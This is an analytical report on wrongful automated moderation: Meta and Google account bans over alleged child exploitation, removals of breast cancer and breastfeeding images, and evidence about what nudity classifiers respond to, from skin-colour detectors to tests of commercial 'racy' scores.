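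Willner's argument also extends to pictures of clothed children, because people can collect those for sexual purposes too. YouTube may turn off comments, live chat or recommendations for videos that show children but break no rule. These measures reduce the number of strangers who see a child, and they don't accuse the family of anything, so they are a better fit for most of the risk that worries Willner.

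Offenders' habits may also affect what a classifier learns. If the confirmed abuse images used for training include family pictures that offenders collected, or that reviewers confirmed under a broad rule, the classifier will learn to flag similar pictures. Nobody outside the companies knows how common such examples are.

Willner also pointed to the volume of decisions, which may run into the millions every year, and said that anyone who rolls the dice that often is "going to roll snake eyes". Some mistakes are unavoidable at that scale. But if each reviewer errs once in a hundred decisions, two reviewers judging independently should both err only about once in ten thousand. Google had Watkins's explanation and still refused her several times, and its agents told her why. That looks much more like people applying a rule consistently than like bad luck.

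### Bans that name no picture

In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users began to complain that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC to say that Meta had wrongly banned them, for this or other reasons. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*, published that August, tells several of their stories. Meta had not told any of them which post broke the rules.

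Meta has admitted some mistakes. *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (Woodrow, 2025) reports that the San Francisco station KGO asked Meta about three users. One was Charles Fossett-Lee, whose business, My Gym Santa Barbara, runs gymnastics classes for children from three months to fifteen years old. Meta had removed the gym's accounts, his personal account and an account for the family husky. Another was Diego Urbina, 19, who said Meta had refused his appeal in less than a minute. A Meta spokesperson said its teams had reviewed these accounts and found they "had been removed in error".

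Meta upheld its ban on the third user without explaining what that user had done. This makes the two admissions somewhat more credible, since the company evidently did not restore every account a reporter asked about. Woodrow asked why the mistakes had happened but got no answer, and Fossett-Lee could only wonder whether he had shown a child's stomach.

The same thing happened a year later to Jack Rastorfer, a 19-year-old in Kansas who films athletes and sporting events. PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026) retells a report by the local station FOX4. In July 2026 Meta disabled his Instagram account, which had nearly 20,000 followers, under its rules on the sexualisation of children. He appealed, saying the account had nothing to do with children, and Meta rejected the appeal. After FOX4 reached an employee, Meta acknowledged the error and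 restored the account but did not answer questions about the cause. Meta also told the TV station WRTV that it had wrongly removed Amy Ladaw-Ortiz's accounts, and restored them within hours of the station's inquiry.

Two widely shared cases involve dogs, and the evidence for them is weaker. On 28 June 2025 Rochelle Marinato, who owns a Pilates equipment business on Australia's Gold Coast, posted a video of her three dogs looking out of a window. Meta suspended her account the same day. PetaPixel's *Meta Bans Instagram User for Posting Video of her Dogs*, which draws on Sky News Australia, reports that Meta found the video in breach of its rules on child sexual exploitation and nudity. But the part of Meta's email that it quotes refers to the whole account and to "account integrity", and does not mention a video. Marinato got her accounts back by paying an intermediary, so there is no public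 admission of error, although nothing about the video suggests she broke a rule.

In October 2025, Alex Baty, a New Zealander living in Australia, changed his Instagram profile picture to a photo of himself shirtless on a balcony with his dog in his lap. Within hours, Meta banned him for alleged child exploitation. Baty inferred from the timing that the photo had led to the ban, according to Instinct Magazine's *META Madness* (2026), which retells a report by the New Zealand outlet Stuff. Meta reinstated him with an apology some weeks later, but banned him from all its platforms a week after that.

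Michael Daubs, a lecturer at the University of Otago quoted in the same article, notes that such software can mistake an apple for a naked body part. A classifier could therefore in principle have identified a child in Baty's picture, or skin in Marinato's. But the pictures may have had nothing to do with the ban.

In other cases, no one has admitted a mistake. Meta banned Simon Richards in 2026, days after he photographed the Vancouver Half Marathon, and told him it had reported the matter to NCMEC. Richards strongly denies the allegation and told CTV News that Meta never said which images had led to the ban. Meta did not reply to the broadcaster. His case resembles Rastorfer's, but that doesn't establish that the ban was wrong.

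Restoring an account is not conclusive either. Meta banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, in May 2025. A human moderator reviewed the account in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July Instagram told him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong". Hours after the BBC asked about the case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. Meta restored his Facebook account two days later. It did not explain any of these reversals, and it is hard to treat any of them as its considered judgement.

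### Why the trigger may not be an image

Meta bases its enforcement on much more than pictures, but people who lose an account tend to search their recent pictures for one that a machine could have misread.

Bans spread between linked accounts. The account for Fossett-Lee's husky presumably had no posts about children, and Marinato's Pilates business lost its account because it was connected to her personal one. The AI Incident Database's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025), a copy of a report by the Los Angeles station KABC, describes a children's intensive-care nurse who lost her account over alleged child exploitation. Her boyfriend's building company, whose account used her email address, also lost its page. A reporter who had heard only from the boyfriend might have wrongly concluded that the software mistook photos of patios for abuse.

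Behaviour can also lead to a ban. Meta's rule on child exploitation covers "content, activity, or interactions". Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, found that from 18 July 2025 the company's published guidelines allowed it to disable an account for liking or saving forbidden content. The earlier version mentioned only restricting some features. Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) says that in 2025 the company automatically removed more than four million accounts that had shown potentially suspicious activity related to children. If one in a hundred of those removals was wrong, 40,000 people would have lost an account without an image classifier making a mistake.

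Some accounts may be deleted over real abuse material that someone else posted. Meta deleted the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group Athenia Rodney has run for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a New York Times report, says hackers had taken over the accounts. If the hackers posted abusive material, the detector may have flagged the images correctly while Meta punished the wrong person.

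The case of a 21-year-old in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations even when the user cooperates fully. She suspected that she was banned over a photograph of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because she thinks they look a little younger than they are. She also used the account to send videos to her younger sister and to interact with other people under 18. The photograph, the contact with minors or something she never thought of could have led to the ban. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case, but did not say what had caused the ban.

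The cases Meta has admitted are good evidence that it bans innocent people, but all of these cases are very weak evidence about what its image classifier responds to. Learning that from a case would require the image and some confirmation that it was the trigger, which Meta has not provided in any of them.

The Google Photos complaints of early 2026 have the same weakness and less reporting behind them. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected them from anonymous Reddit posts. One user had synced a WhatsApp backup that included old baptism photographs and swimming-pool pictures from 15 years earlier. Google temporarily disabled the account and removed files without identifying them, then refused an appeal within ten minutes. Nobody has confirmed an error. The user was guessing that the baptism or pool pictures had been flagged. A WhatsApp backup may also contain files other people sent,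 so the flagged file could have been a forwarded picture that matched a known hash.

The other main case is a little stronger. After a freelancer backed up 6,000 photographs of a niece and nephews to a second Google account, Google disabled the account. The freelancer also lost access to work platforms, a payment service and home security cameras that depended on it. On a second appeal, the freelancer asked for a specialist to review the case by hand and pointed to family videos, including some from the day the niece was born. Google restored the account within 24 hours. According to Google's help page, a reviewer re-evaluates second appeals, so a person probably decided to restore the account. But nobody outside Google knows which of the 6,000 photographs were flagged.

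### Meta's figures for its new moderation system

While these complaints were growing, Meta was replacing much of its moderation system with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the models had taken over roughly half of the requests human moderators used to handle. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026.

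Meta says that in its tests since March 2026, the new models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10 percent more violations. The 13 percent figure covers content policies in general, and Meta has given no separate figure for child exploitation. One employee told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

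Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that new systems caught more than twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation content (adults offering or asking for sex) as people did, and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60 percent. These results don't necessarily apply to family photographs.

According to the page, Meta tests a new system by comparing the system's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers, so a mistake presumably means a decision those reviewers disagree with. If they would have upheld a ban over a child's silly video, as Google's staff did, a model that does the same will score as correct. The Decoder adds that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, which makes them more likely to reproduce the reviewers' habits, good or bad.

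According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but it differs from the usual measure of precision because Meta divides its mistakes by all the content people posted, nearly all of which no system would ever flag.

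A limit of 0.1 percent on 200 billion posts allows up to 200 million wrongful removals. Meta removed 13 million pieces of child exploitation content in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of those removals had been wrong, they would have made up less than 0.01 percent of 200 billion posts. The published rate could therefore be correct at almost any level of accuracy on child exploitation. It also counts posts rather than banned accounts.

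Meta also disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in the same quarter. It did not say when this happened or which rules the bug affected. Baty's first ban fell in that quarter, as did many others, but nothing connects it with the bug.

The company told WRTV and KGO that it had seen no significant increase in incorrect enforcement. That may be true of the error rate, but a constant rate still produces more wrongful bans when a company bans more accounts. Spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases confirm that the earlier system had a problem but aren't evidence against the new models.

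It is less clear who now decides an appeal. Constantin writes that Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take on more of the appeals, but according to the company's own page from that month, people make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. In July, one automated assistant passed Rastorfer to another. He could not see who or what had refused his appeal, so his experience doesn't disprove Meta's statement, but any human reviewer who looked at his sports videos missed something that Meta conceded after a television station called.

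### The Oversight Board on account bans

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, first took up account bans in 2026, in a case that did not involve children. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June, the Board agreed that Meta was right to ban an Instagram user who had posted violent threats against a journalist.

When the Board invited public comments, however, it received more than 750 that met its terms, mostly about other people's bans. Many commenters said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing like it. Some said strangers had broken into their accounts, and others said Meta had banned them for interacting with posts it had allowed. These statements are unverified and come from people who chose to write in, and a few may well be false. They match what reporters found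 in the cases that Meta later reversed, but they can't show how common such errors are.

The Board's findings about Meta's procedures are better supported, because Meta answered the Board's questions. For most violations, an account receives strikes, which bring increasing restrictions and expire after a year. But Meta may disable an account after a single violation it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation content. The Board found that Meta had no clear framework for deciding what counts as egregious, and that its published explanations contradicted each other. One page listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and another listed it after ten strikes.

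The Board also found no intermediate penalty between the two systems. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops users from broadcasting live, a feature many never use. The Board thought a long but temporary suspension could be fairer where there are mitigating circumstances.

That gap matters for harmless pictures. If a rule allows one mistake, a reviewer who is unsure about a family photograph can remove it, warn the parent and wait to see whether anything else turns up. Without that allowance, the reviewer has to decide right away whether to act against the parent. Meta has said it is willing to spare users without malicious intent, but this would help only if somebody found out what the intent was, and many commenters said they had been unable to appeal.

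Under the principles the Board set out for the whole industry, companies should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played in the decision, let them give written reasons when they appeal, and send borderline cases to human reviewers first. Naming the rule would not have helped Fossett-Lee, who already knew it but did not have the picture, if there was one. Meta publicly answers every formal recommendation from the Board, but the Board made none here because the case was a pilot.

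## Breast cancer and breastfeeding images removed as nudity

Meta's account bans reveal little about its image classifiers because the company did not identify the pictures. An older case about adult nudity is better documented. The Oversight Board's decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (case 2020-004-IG-UA) describes the image in detail, and Facebook, as Meta was then called, confirmed that software alone had found and removed it.

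### Eight photographs on a pink background

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture, without a caption, for Pink October, a yearly breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture had a Portuguese title and eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed a woman's uncovered nipple, and in the other three the nipple was out of shot or covered by a hand.

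A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The user appealed, but a person may never have looked at the appeal. Facebook noticed its mistake only after the Board selected the case, and it restored the post in early December, when the campaign was over.

Facebook's written rule banned uncovered female nipples except in health-related situations, with breast cancer awareness listed as an example. Facebook and the Board agreed that the exception covered the post. To reach the same answer, the software had to determine four things.

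It had to find a nipple. The removal suggests that it did, though Facebook has not published the score.

The detector also had to classify the nipple as a woman's, because the rule treats men's and women's nipples differently. In a close-up without a face, the shape of the chest is almost the only clue to sex, and it is an imperfect one. Some men have noticeable breasts, and men get breast cancer too. In this picture, the shape correctly indicated a woman.

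The words "breast cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the image, and the Oversight Board found that the software had failed to recognise them.

Facebook admitted that its automated process had missed the image's purpose. In the San Francisco father's case, the proof of a medical purpose was a nurse's request, which no photograph could show. The Brazilian image contained its own proof, because anyone who read Portuguese would have understood eight labelled photographs of skin changes under a title about cancer. Facebook's rule allowed nudity when the user clearly indicated an educational or medical reason, and an image can contain that indication. The removal was therefore an error of perception, which the appeal failed to correct.

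### An accurate nipple detector, or something cruder

The classifier may have learned to recognise a woman's nipple quite accurately. If so, it identified the picture's content correctly, and the mistake was deleting the post without applying the exceptions. Or it may have learned a cruder cue, such as a large area of bare skin or the curve of a breast, which would give the same result on most nude pictures.

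Both explanations predict the removal, because five of the photographs show nipples. The other three could have helped to show which explanation is right. If Facebook had cut those three out and scored them separately, high scores would have suggested that the detector was responding to skin or shape, since an accurate nipple detector should give them low scores. Neither Facebook nor the Board reported such a test. Outsiders can run one only on filters they have access to, as journalists did when they gave commercial filters a photograph of a breast examination.

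Meta's reply, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2023), suggests that the detector's training data did include the exceptions, but very few of them. Meta writes that its models learn from posts that reviewers have confirmed as breaking or not breaking its policies. If so, the model was trained to detect posts that break the nudity rule, not every post that shows a nipple. Meta says that posts about breast cancer are rare on Instagram compared with nudity that breaks the rules, so the model had fewer examples of them to learn from.

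Suppose 10,000 training posts show a woman's nipple, and 20 of them are about breast cancer while the rest break the rule. A model that flags all of them classifies 99.8 percent correctly. Learning the breast cancer exception would raise its accuracy on these posts by at most 0.2 percentage points, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn it, even when the image contains all the information needed to apply it.

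This seems the most likely explanation of the Brazilian case, though the cruder one remains possible. The model would have learned the ban on visible nipples but not the exception to it. That isn't quite proxy reliance, because the rule's definition of nudity includes visible nipples.

Meta also says that it typically launches automated removal only when the software is at least as accurate as human reviewers. The software may well be that accurate overall and still get a small group of posts wrong nearly every time. The Board sensibly recommended that the company continuously audit a statistically representative sample of its automated removals. But a representative sample of 1,000 posts from the hypothetical 10,000 would contain only about two on breast cancer, so auditors would have to search for those posts specifically.

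### Reading the words "breast cancer"

The Board's first recommendation was to improve the detection of images with text overlay, meaning words that are part of the picture. Meta agreed to do better but said its systems had failed "not because they didn't recognize the words", since their predictions already took overlaid text into account. The software may therefore have recognized the Portuguese title and given it too little weight, though Meta doesn't say outright that the title was recognized.

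Meta deployed better detection of written references to breast cancer on Instagram in July 2021, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). That November, Meta (2021) described in a quarterly update a further "layer of granularity" in its nudity detection, intended to leave up health-related images. The Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) reports that Meta also built a classifier to identify health content in the image itself.

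Meta measured the effect of the repair by counting posts that its software sent to a human reviewer but would previously have removed. It reported 2,500 such posts from 25 February to 27 March 2023. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) cites 1,000 for 21 March to 18 April, and the ovulation decision cites 3,500 over 30 days in 2023. The last figure is the sum of the other two, so they may describe different parts of the repair, but neither Meta nor the Board explains how the figures are related.

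Even the lowest figure means more than thirty posts a day that software would once have deleted on its own. The figures don't show how many of those posts the reviewers then allowed, so they don't measure how many mistakes were avoided. They also come from the spring, while most such posts presumably appear during Pink October. The Board had asked for the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers reversed, which would have been far more useful. Meta (2023) moved that request to a list of long-term projects on which it expected no significant news within two years.

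A system that detects the words "breast cancer" has not necessarily recognised that a post is educational. Meta says it cannot train its software to ignore every post containing those words, because some people attach them to pictures that break the rules. A picture can also teach self-examination without the words. The phrase is a second proxy that partly offsets the first, a visible nipple.

Text is a better proxy than most because the exception depends on the user indicating a purpose, and users usually do that in words. Meta also uses it sensibly, at least in the posts it counted, which it sent to human review instead of exempting automatically.

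Two posts from March 2023 suggest that the repair was narrow. In one, a member of a Facebook group for women in Pakistan with reproductive health conditions shared a photograph of four types of cervical mucus, with a description written over each. In the other, an Instagram account about menstrual education showed vaginal discharge on a person's fingers, under a Spanish headline about recognising ovulation. Meta's automated systems flagged both posts, and Meta removed them under its ban on imagery of sexual activity, which also covers by-products of sex. Meta later accepted that its medical exception applied to both.

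Both posts date from the weeks in which Meta counted the 2,500 posts it rescued. The labels and the headline should have given some help to software that recognised educational purpose, but none to software that had mainly learned the vocabulary of breast cancer. The Oversight Board doesn't say whether software or a reviewer made the final decision, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Words can also count against a harmless post. The Korean article *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?* ("Are 'pregnancy' and 'womb' sensitive words?"; Kim, 2026) summarises a BBC report about a woman who sells pregnancy body pillows. Instagram removed her advertisement in January 2025, and by her account Meta told her on the phone that the word "pregnancy" was the problem. She took the word out of her product names and web addresses, and Meta lifted the restriction after ten months of discussion. If she understood the explanation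 correctly, Meta restricted the advertisement over a word that usually indicates a health topic.

### Wrongful removals after the repair

The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) describes an animated video on how to examine one's breasts, which a Facebook user posted in April 2014. It had fewer than 500 views. Meta removed it as nudity nine years later, then restored it when the Board asked about it. The ban, as the Board quotes it, applied to imagery of "real nude adults", so a cartoon breast arguably fell outside it even without the exception for breast cancer awareness. A detector that responds to a drawn nipple as it does to a photographed one would explain the removal, but so might a complaint from another user. The Board found it unclear why Meta had acted after nine years.

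Six of fifteen posts that Meta removed after Pink October 2024 were also drawings, which illustrated symptoms and had visible nipples. Five others showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four were pictures of people with captions about their experience of the disease. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) acknowledges that the company removed all fifteen in error.

By then the rule covered digital images whether or not they looked realistic, so only the health exception protected the illustrations. After a mastectomy, some women have a nipple tattooed where the original was. The tattoo is meant to look like a nipple, and a detector may mistake it for one. Meta didn't consider this a mistake. It counted the tattoos as visible nipples and allowed them because of the mastectomy.

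The posts about scars and tattoos carried hashtags such as #breastcancer, and the personal stories had explanatory captions. So at least nine of the fifteen posts included the kind of written clue that the repair was supposed to use, although it was in the accompanying text and not on the image. If the classifier had acted alone, as in Brazil, this would be strong evidence against it. Neither Meta nor the Oversight Board says whether it did.

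The evidence about appeals is firmer. Meta declined to guarantee human review of every nudity appeal, saying that reviewers already handle most of them unless the company is short of capacity. But all fifteen posts stayed down until the Board got involved, so either reviewers upheld the removals or no one reviewed them.

### Breaking the rule and disliking the rule

If a removal followed the rule, as with the Australian boy's video, the detector worked correctly, and any objection is to the rule itself. Better software can prevent removals that the rule doesn't call for, but it will also apply a disputed rule more thoroughly.

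Campaigners often object both to how a rule is enforced and to the rule itself. In its open letter *ADD YOUR NAME* (2026), the British charity Breast Cancer Now says that in October 2026 Meta deleted some of its posts for nudity and hid others behind a "sensitive content" screen. Meta's policy *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, as it stood in November 2026, allowed female nipples in a medical or health context, with a label warning that the content may be sensitive. If the charity describes its posts correctly, the deletions broke this policy but the screens followed it. The charity asks Meta to enforce its policy sensibly, but also to end the screens. That would require a different policy, because under this one even a perfect detector would put a warning on every picture from the charity that showed a nipple.

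The same test applies to a drawing of the vulva that the Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, posted to explain vulval cancer. The charity's chief executive says Instagram deleted it for breaking the rules. Meta's policy allows such images behind a label, so the deletion looks like an error, though Meta did not comment on the case. Kim also reports a survey by the campaign group CensHERship, in which 96 percent of nearly 200 people working in women's health said they had faced restrictions. That figure can't serve as an error rate because it combines deletions, warning screens and reduced reach, some of which the rules permit, and because people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part.

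A 2023 Oversight Board decision concerned a transgender and non-binary couple who had posted pictures of themselves bare-chested with their nipples covered, and captions about surgery, according to BetaNews' *Oversight Board recommends Meta change its policies*. Meta removed two posts and later agreed that it shouldn't have. Neither broke its nudity policy, The Sun Malaysia's *Meta says reviewing call to make adult nudity policies more inclusive* reports. The Board also criticised the policy itself, calling its restrictions and exceptions "confusing", particularly for transgender and non-binary people, according to Popular Science's *Facebook and Instagram might revamp their nudity policies*.

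Sometimes it isn't clear which rule a removal should be compared with. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) concerned four posts, and the Board overturned Meta's decision on three. Meta had an unpublished exception for some images of bare-chested indigenous women, and the Board asked it to publish the exception. Horten, an expert quoted by the business technology site Verdict, complained more generally that Meta's public nudity policy differs from its internal guidance to moderators. When the two differ, a removal can follow one and break the other. A model trained on moderators' decisions will tend to learn the internal version, which users can't read.

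For the indigenous women, the Board suggested that reviewers could use hashtags or visual clues, such as cultural symbols, to decide which posts to pass to specialists. These clues are also proxies and, like Meta's text detection, would be used to select doubtful pictures for a closer look.

### Breastfeeding photographs

Complaints from other users led to most of Facebook's early removals of breastfeeding photographs. In December 2008, thousands of people joined an online protest against the removals. Facebook replied that it allowed breastfeeding pictures as long as they showed no nipple or areola. By 2015, its published standards allowed photographs of women actively breastfeeding.

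Many of those early removals followed the rule in force at the time. The protesters had good reason to object to that rule, but the removals are evidence about the rule and the people who complained, and have almost no bearing on what image classifiers learned later.

Meta's policy now restricts breastfeeding images less than images of breast cancer checks. It allows visible nipples in breastfeeding images and does not list a warning label or an age limit for them. It also exempts breastfeeding from its general ban on images of squeezed breasts. Meta would therefore break its own rule if it removed an ordinary nursing photograph under this policy.

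Wrongly removing a breastfeeding photograph would also be harder to excuse than the error in Brazil, because the nursing baby is in plain view and the software doesn't need to read a title or infer a purpose. The baby's mouth often covers the nipple, so there may be no nudity that needs an exception. A classifier that removed such a picture would probably be responding to skin or the shape of the breast, so these photographs are a better test of that cruder explanation than the Brazilian post was.

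Meta's policy is less clear about some pictures. Its introduction refers to women "actively engaged in breast-feeding", while the detailed rule refers to a breastfeeding *context*. A picture of a mother using a breast pump, or holding a baby who has fallen asleep after a feed, seems to fit the second description better than the first. If the baby is naked, Meta's separate standard on child nudity may also apply, so the breastfeeding exception in the adult rule may not be enough to allow the picture.

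The evidence of recent mistakes is thin. An essay in The Conversation mentions numerous reports of social media companies censoring posts about breastfeeding and caesarean sections, but it does not describe a particular nursing photograph. It argues that women's bodies are so widely seen as sexual, whatever the context, that the software fails to recognise other reasons for showing them. That is a plausible guess about the training data. If most of the bare breasts that reviewers label are in posts that break the rules, a model can learn to treat breasts as a violation even if no reviewer thinks breastfeeding is sexual.

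No breastfeeding case up to 2026 seems to be as well documented as the Brazilian one, in which the picture was described publicly and the company confirmed that a classifier removed it without human involvement. Software has very probably removed some breastfeeding photographs wrongly, since they pass through the same kind of system and are also rare compared with ordinary nudity. But a mother whose picture is taken down usually can't tell whether software or a reviewer removed it.

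A stricter rule may also have applied to her. Meta's advertiser version of *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* says that advertisements showing female nipples in a breastfeeding context should target only adults. A lactation consultant could post a nursing photograph on Instagram without breaking any rule, but if she then paid to promote it to seventeen-year-olds, she could lose the advertisement even though the detector had made no mistake.

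## Skin colour, underwear and costume as cues

In the Brazilian breast cancer case, nobody outside Facebook could tell whether the software had detected nipples or just a lot of bare skin. It is easier to tell what the earliest nudity detectors responded to, because their designers wrote rules by hand for what skin looks like and how much of it a picture had to contain to be flagged.

### Counting skin-coloured pixels

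*Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) describes a program that looks first for skin and then for body parts. *Naked People Skin Filter* (Fleck and Forsyth) explains the first step. Skin gets its colour from red blood and yellow-to-brown melanin, so its hues fall within a limited range and are never extremely vivid. Skin also has little texture. The program therefore marks every pixel whose colour falls within set limits and whose surroundings are smooth, then enlarges the marked areas a little to include shiny patches. If these areas cover at least 30 percent of the picture, the program looks for long, roughly cylindrical shapes and tries to join them into limbs, hips or a trunk.

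In *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (1999), Forsyth and Fleck tested a program that looks for skin and then for body parts on 565 pictures of nudes and 4,289 other pictures. The skin step alone flagged 79 percent of the nudes and 11 percent of the other pictures. Adding the search for body parts cut the false positives to 4 percent, but the program then detected only 43 percent of the nudes.

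Nudes are rare in most collections, so most of the skin step's flags would be wrong. Forsyth and Fleck concluded that skin detection alone could not be a useful tool.

Wood, desert sand, some kinds of rock, some foods and animal fur could all pass for skin. Even with the second step, the program flagged 12 of 20 pictures from a stock-photo disc of desserts and 8 of 20 from a disc of the Colorado plateau. It flagged only 3 of 20 from a disc called "Beautiful women".

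These errors are unusually easy to explain because the program was openly designed to rely on a proxy. Sand passes for skin because its colour and smoothness fall within the program's published limits.

Nudity detectors used skin colour as a cue for a long time. *Skin-color based videos categorization* (2012) shows a video frame in which the software marked sand as skin. *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* (2016) reports that such methods often flag people in swimsuits and pictures of sport, and that the variety of human skin colours makes the task harder. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) proposed another skin-colour rule and reported 97 percent accuracy. More than half of its 780 test pictures were nudes, so the figure is a poor guide to how the rule would perform on an ordinary phone, where nearly every picture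 is harmless.

### Deserts on seized devices

In 2017 Mark Stokes, head of digital and electronics forensics at London's Metropolitan Police, told The Telegraph that the force's software sometimes mistook a picture of a desert for "an indecent image or pornography". Gizmodo quotes him as saying that "lots of people have screen-savers of deserts" and that the software "picks it up thinking it is skin colour".

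Colour is a sensible guess, and the Colorado plateau pictures support it, but Stokes was describing an impression. The police used custom image recognition software that also searched seized devices for drugs, guns and money, and Gizmodo does not explain how it worked. If it was a trained classifier, it could have responded to the smooth curves of the dunes instead of their colour. One test would have been to recolour a flagged desert image blue and score it again. A much lower score would have pointed to colour, and an unchanged score to shape. No such test or count of the flagged deserts seems to be public.

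Other wrongly flagged objects show why the guess about colour needs checking. When Gizmodo tried a different app, which looked for explicit pictures in a phone's camera roll, it flagged a dog, a doughnut and a fully clothed Grace Kelly. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, studied a classifier that also flagged doughnuts, along with sausages and bananas. (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual or otherwise offensive material.) Although doughnuts are roughly skin-coloured, the hole in the middle mattered most to that classifier. In January 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 453* ("Incident 453"), Twitter's automated moderation mistook images of a rocket launch for pornography and wrongly suspended an account. Shape seems the more likely cause there too, although the entry doesn't establish it.

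In all of these errors, the software misperceives the image, for example by mistaking a desert for a person. On a police computer such errors probably do little harm, because an examiner can dismiss the picture at a glance. The software has to be right far more often before anyone can rely on it without checking the pictures. Stokes's force, the Metropolitan Police, expected AI to be ready to detect images of child abuse within "two to three years". It was still exploring the use of AI to grade such images when it later published *Met considers AI to quickly identify child sexual abuse victims*.

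### A man with and without a bra

For *‘There Is No Standard’* (The Guardian, 2023), Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs of men and women through image-screening tools that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell to other businesses. Some of these tools look for pornography and also judge whether a picture is "racy", or sexually suggestive. A score of 97 percent means the tool is very confident that a picture is racy, not that the picture is extremely so.

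Mauro posed for the most informative photographs himself. Microsoft's tool gave him a raciness score below 22 percent when he was bare-chested in long trousers. The score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra, and was 99 percent when he held the bra beside him instead.

The bra covered part of Mauro's chest, so the second photograph showed less skin than the first, but its score from Microsoft's tool still rose by at least 75 points. The amount of bare skin therefore doesn't explain the rise. The 1990s program could not have behaved like this, because covering skin with cloth can only make a picture less likely to meet its 30 percent rule, unless the cloth is skin-coloured.

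The photographs come close to a *matched-pair test*, in which two images differ in only one feature, so any change in score must come from that feature. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm* confirms that Mauro added the bra to the same outfit. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a banned account, because nobody knows which picture led to the ban, or whether any picture did.

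The photographs were taken separately, so Mauro's pose, his arms and the framing could have changed as well as the bra. Such small differences probably can't account for 75 points. The article reports no repeated shots of the same pose, which would have shown how much the score varies when nothing is deliberately changed. It also reports no test with another object. If Mauro had also scored 99 percent while holding up a T-shirt, the bra would not have been the cause.

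Even if the bra did raise the score, it could have done so in two ways. The tool may have learned to associate bras with racy pictures, or it may have learned to associate women with them, and the bra made Mauro look more like a woman. Testing a photograph of a bra on a chair would help distinguish these explanations, because it would contain no person. Because the three photographs cover only one man and one tool, they show that underwear can have a very large effect on a score, but not how often it does.

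### Pregnant bellies, a breast examination and the meaning of "racy"

The journalists' other pictures are less controlled. Microsoft's tool gave two women in underwear a raciness score of 96 percent and two men in underwear 14 percent, but the people, poses and garments all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to sex alone. Google's tool rated a photograph of a pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy, and Microsoft's rated it sexually suggestive with 90 percent confidence.

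They also tested a photograph from the US National Cancer Institute that demonstrates a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest score for raciness, Microsoft's labelled it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82 percent confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". If the picture shows a bare breast, Amazon's label may be accurate, but a service that applied it would still need an exception for medical images, as Instagram did for the pink picture from Brazil. Microsoft's label is wrong, since a clinician's examination is not sexual.

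It is harder to say when a "racy" label is wrong. Abeba Birhane, who studies large image collections, told the Guardian that people can roughly agree on what counts as a table, but that raciness has no "single uncontested definition". Google's published description of the term, quoted in DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), includes "skimpy or sheer clothing". Under that description, underwear is part of what "racy" means rather than a proxy for it, so a high score for a person in a bra may be correct.

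The tool's response to the held bra looks like a clearer error because nobody is wearing the bra, but some people might find a shirtless man more suggestive when he holds one up. If the people who labelled the training pictures thought so, the tool may have reproduced their opinion faithfully. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, guessed that straight men had done much of the labelling and had associated pictures of men exercising with fitness but similar pictures of women with raciness. She also thought that labellers from a more conservative culture could explain the scores. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing who the labellers were and what instructions they had.

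An earlier result is similarly ambiguous. *Large image datasets* (2020), which Birhane co-wrote, scored the pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection, and found an average NSFW score of 0.859 for the class of two-piece bikinis. But each score was the sum of three outputs, one of which was "sexy", and the class contained 24 confirmed voyeur pictures taken on beaches, so some of the high scores were surely justified.

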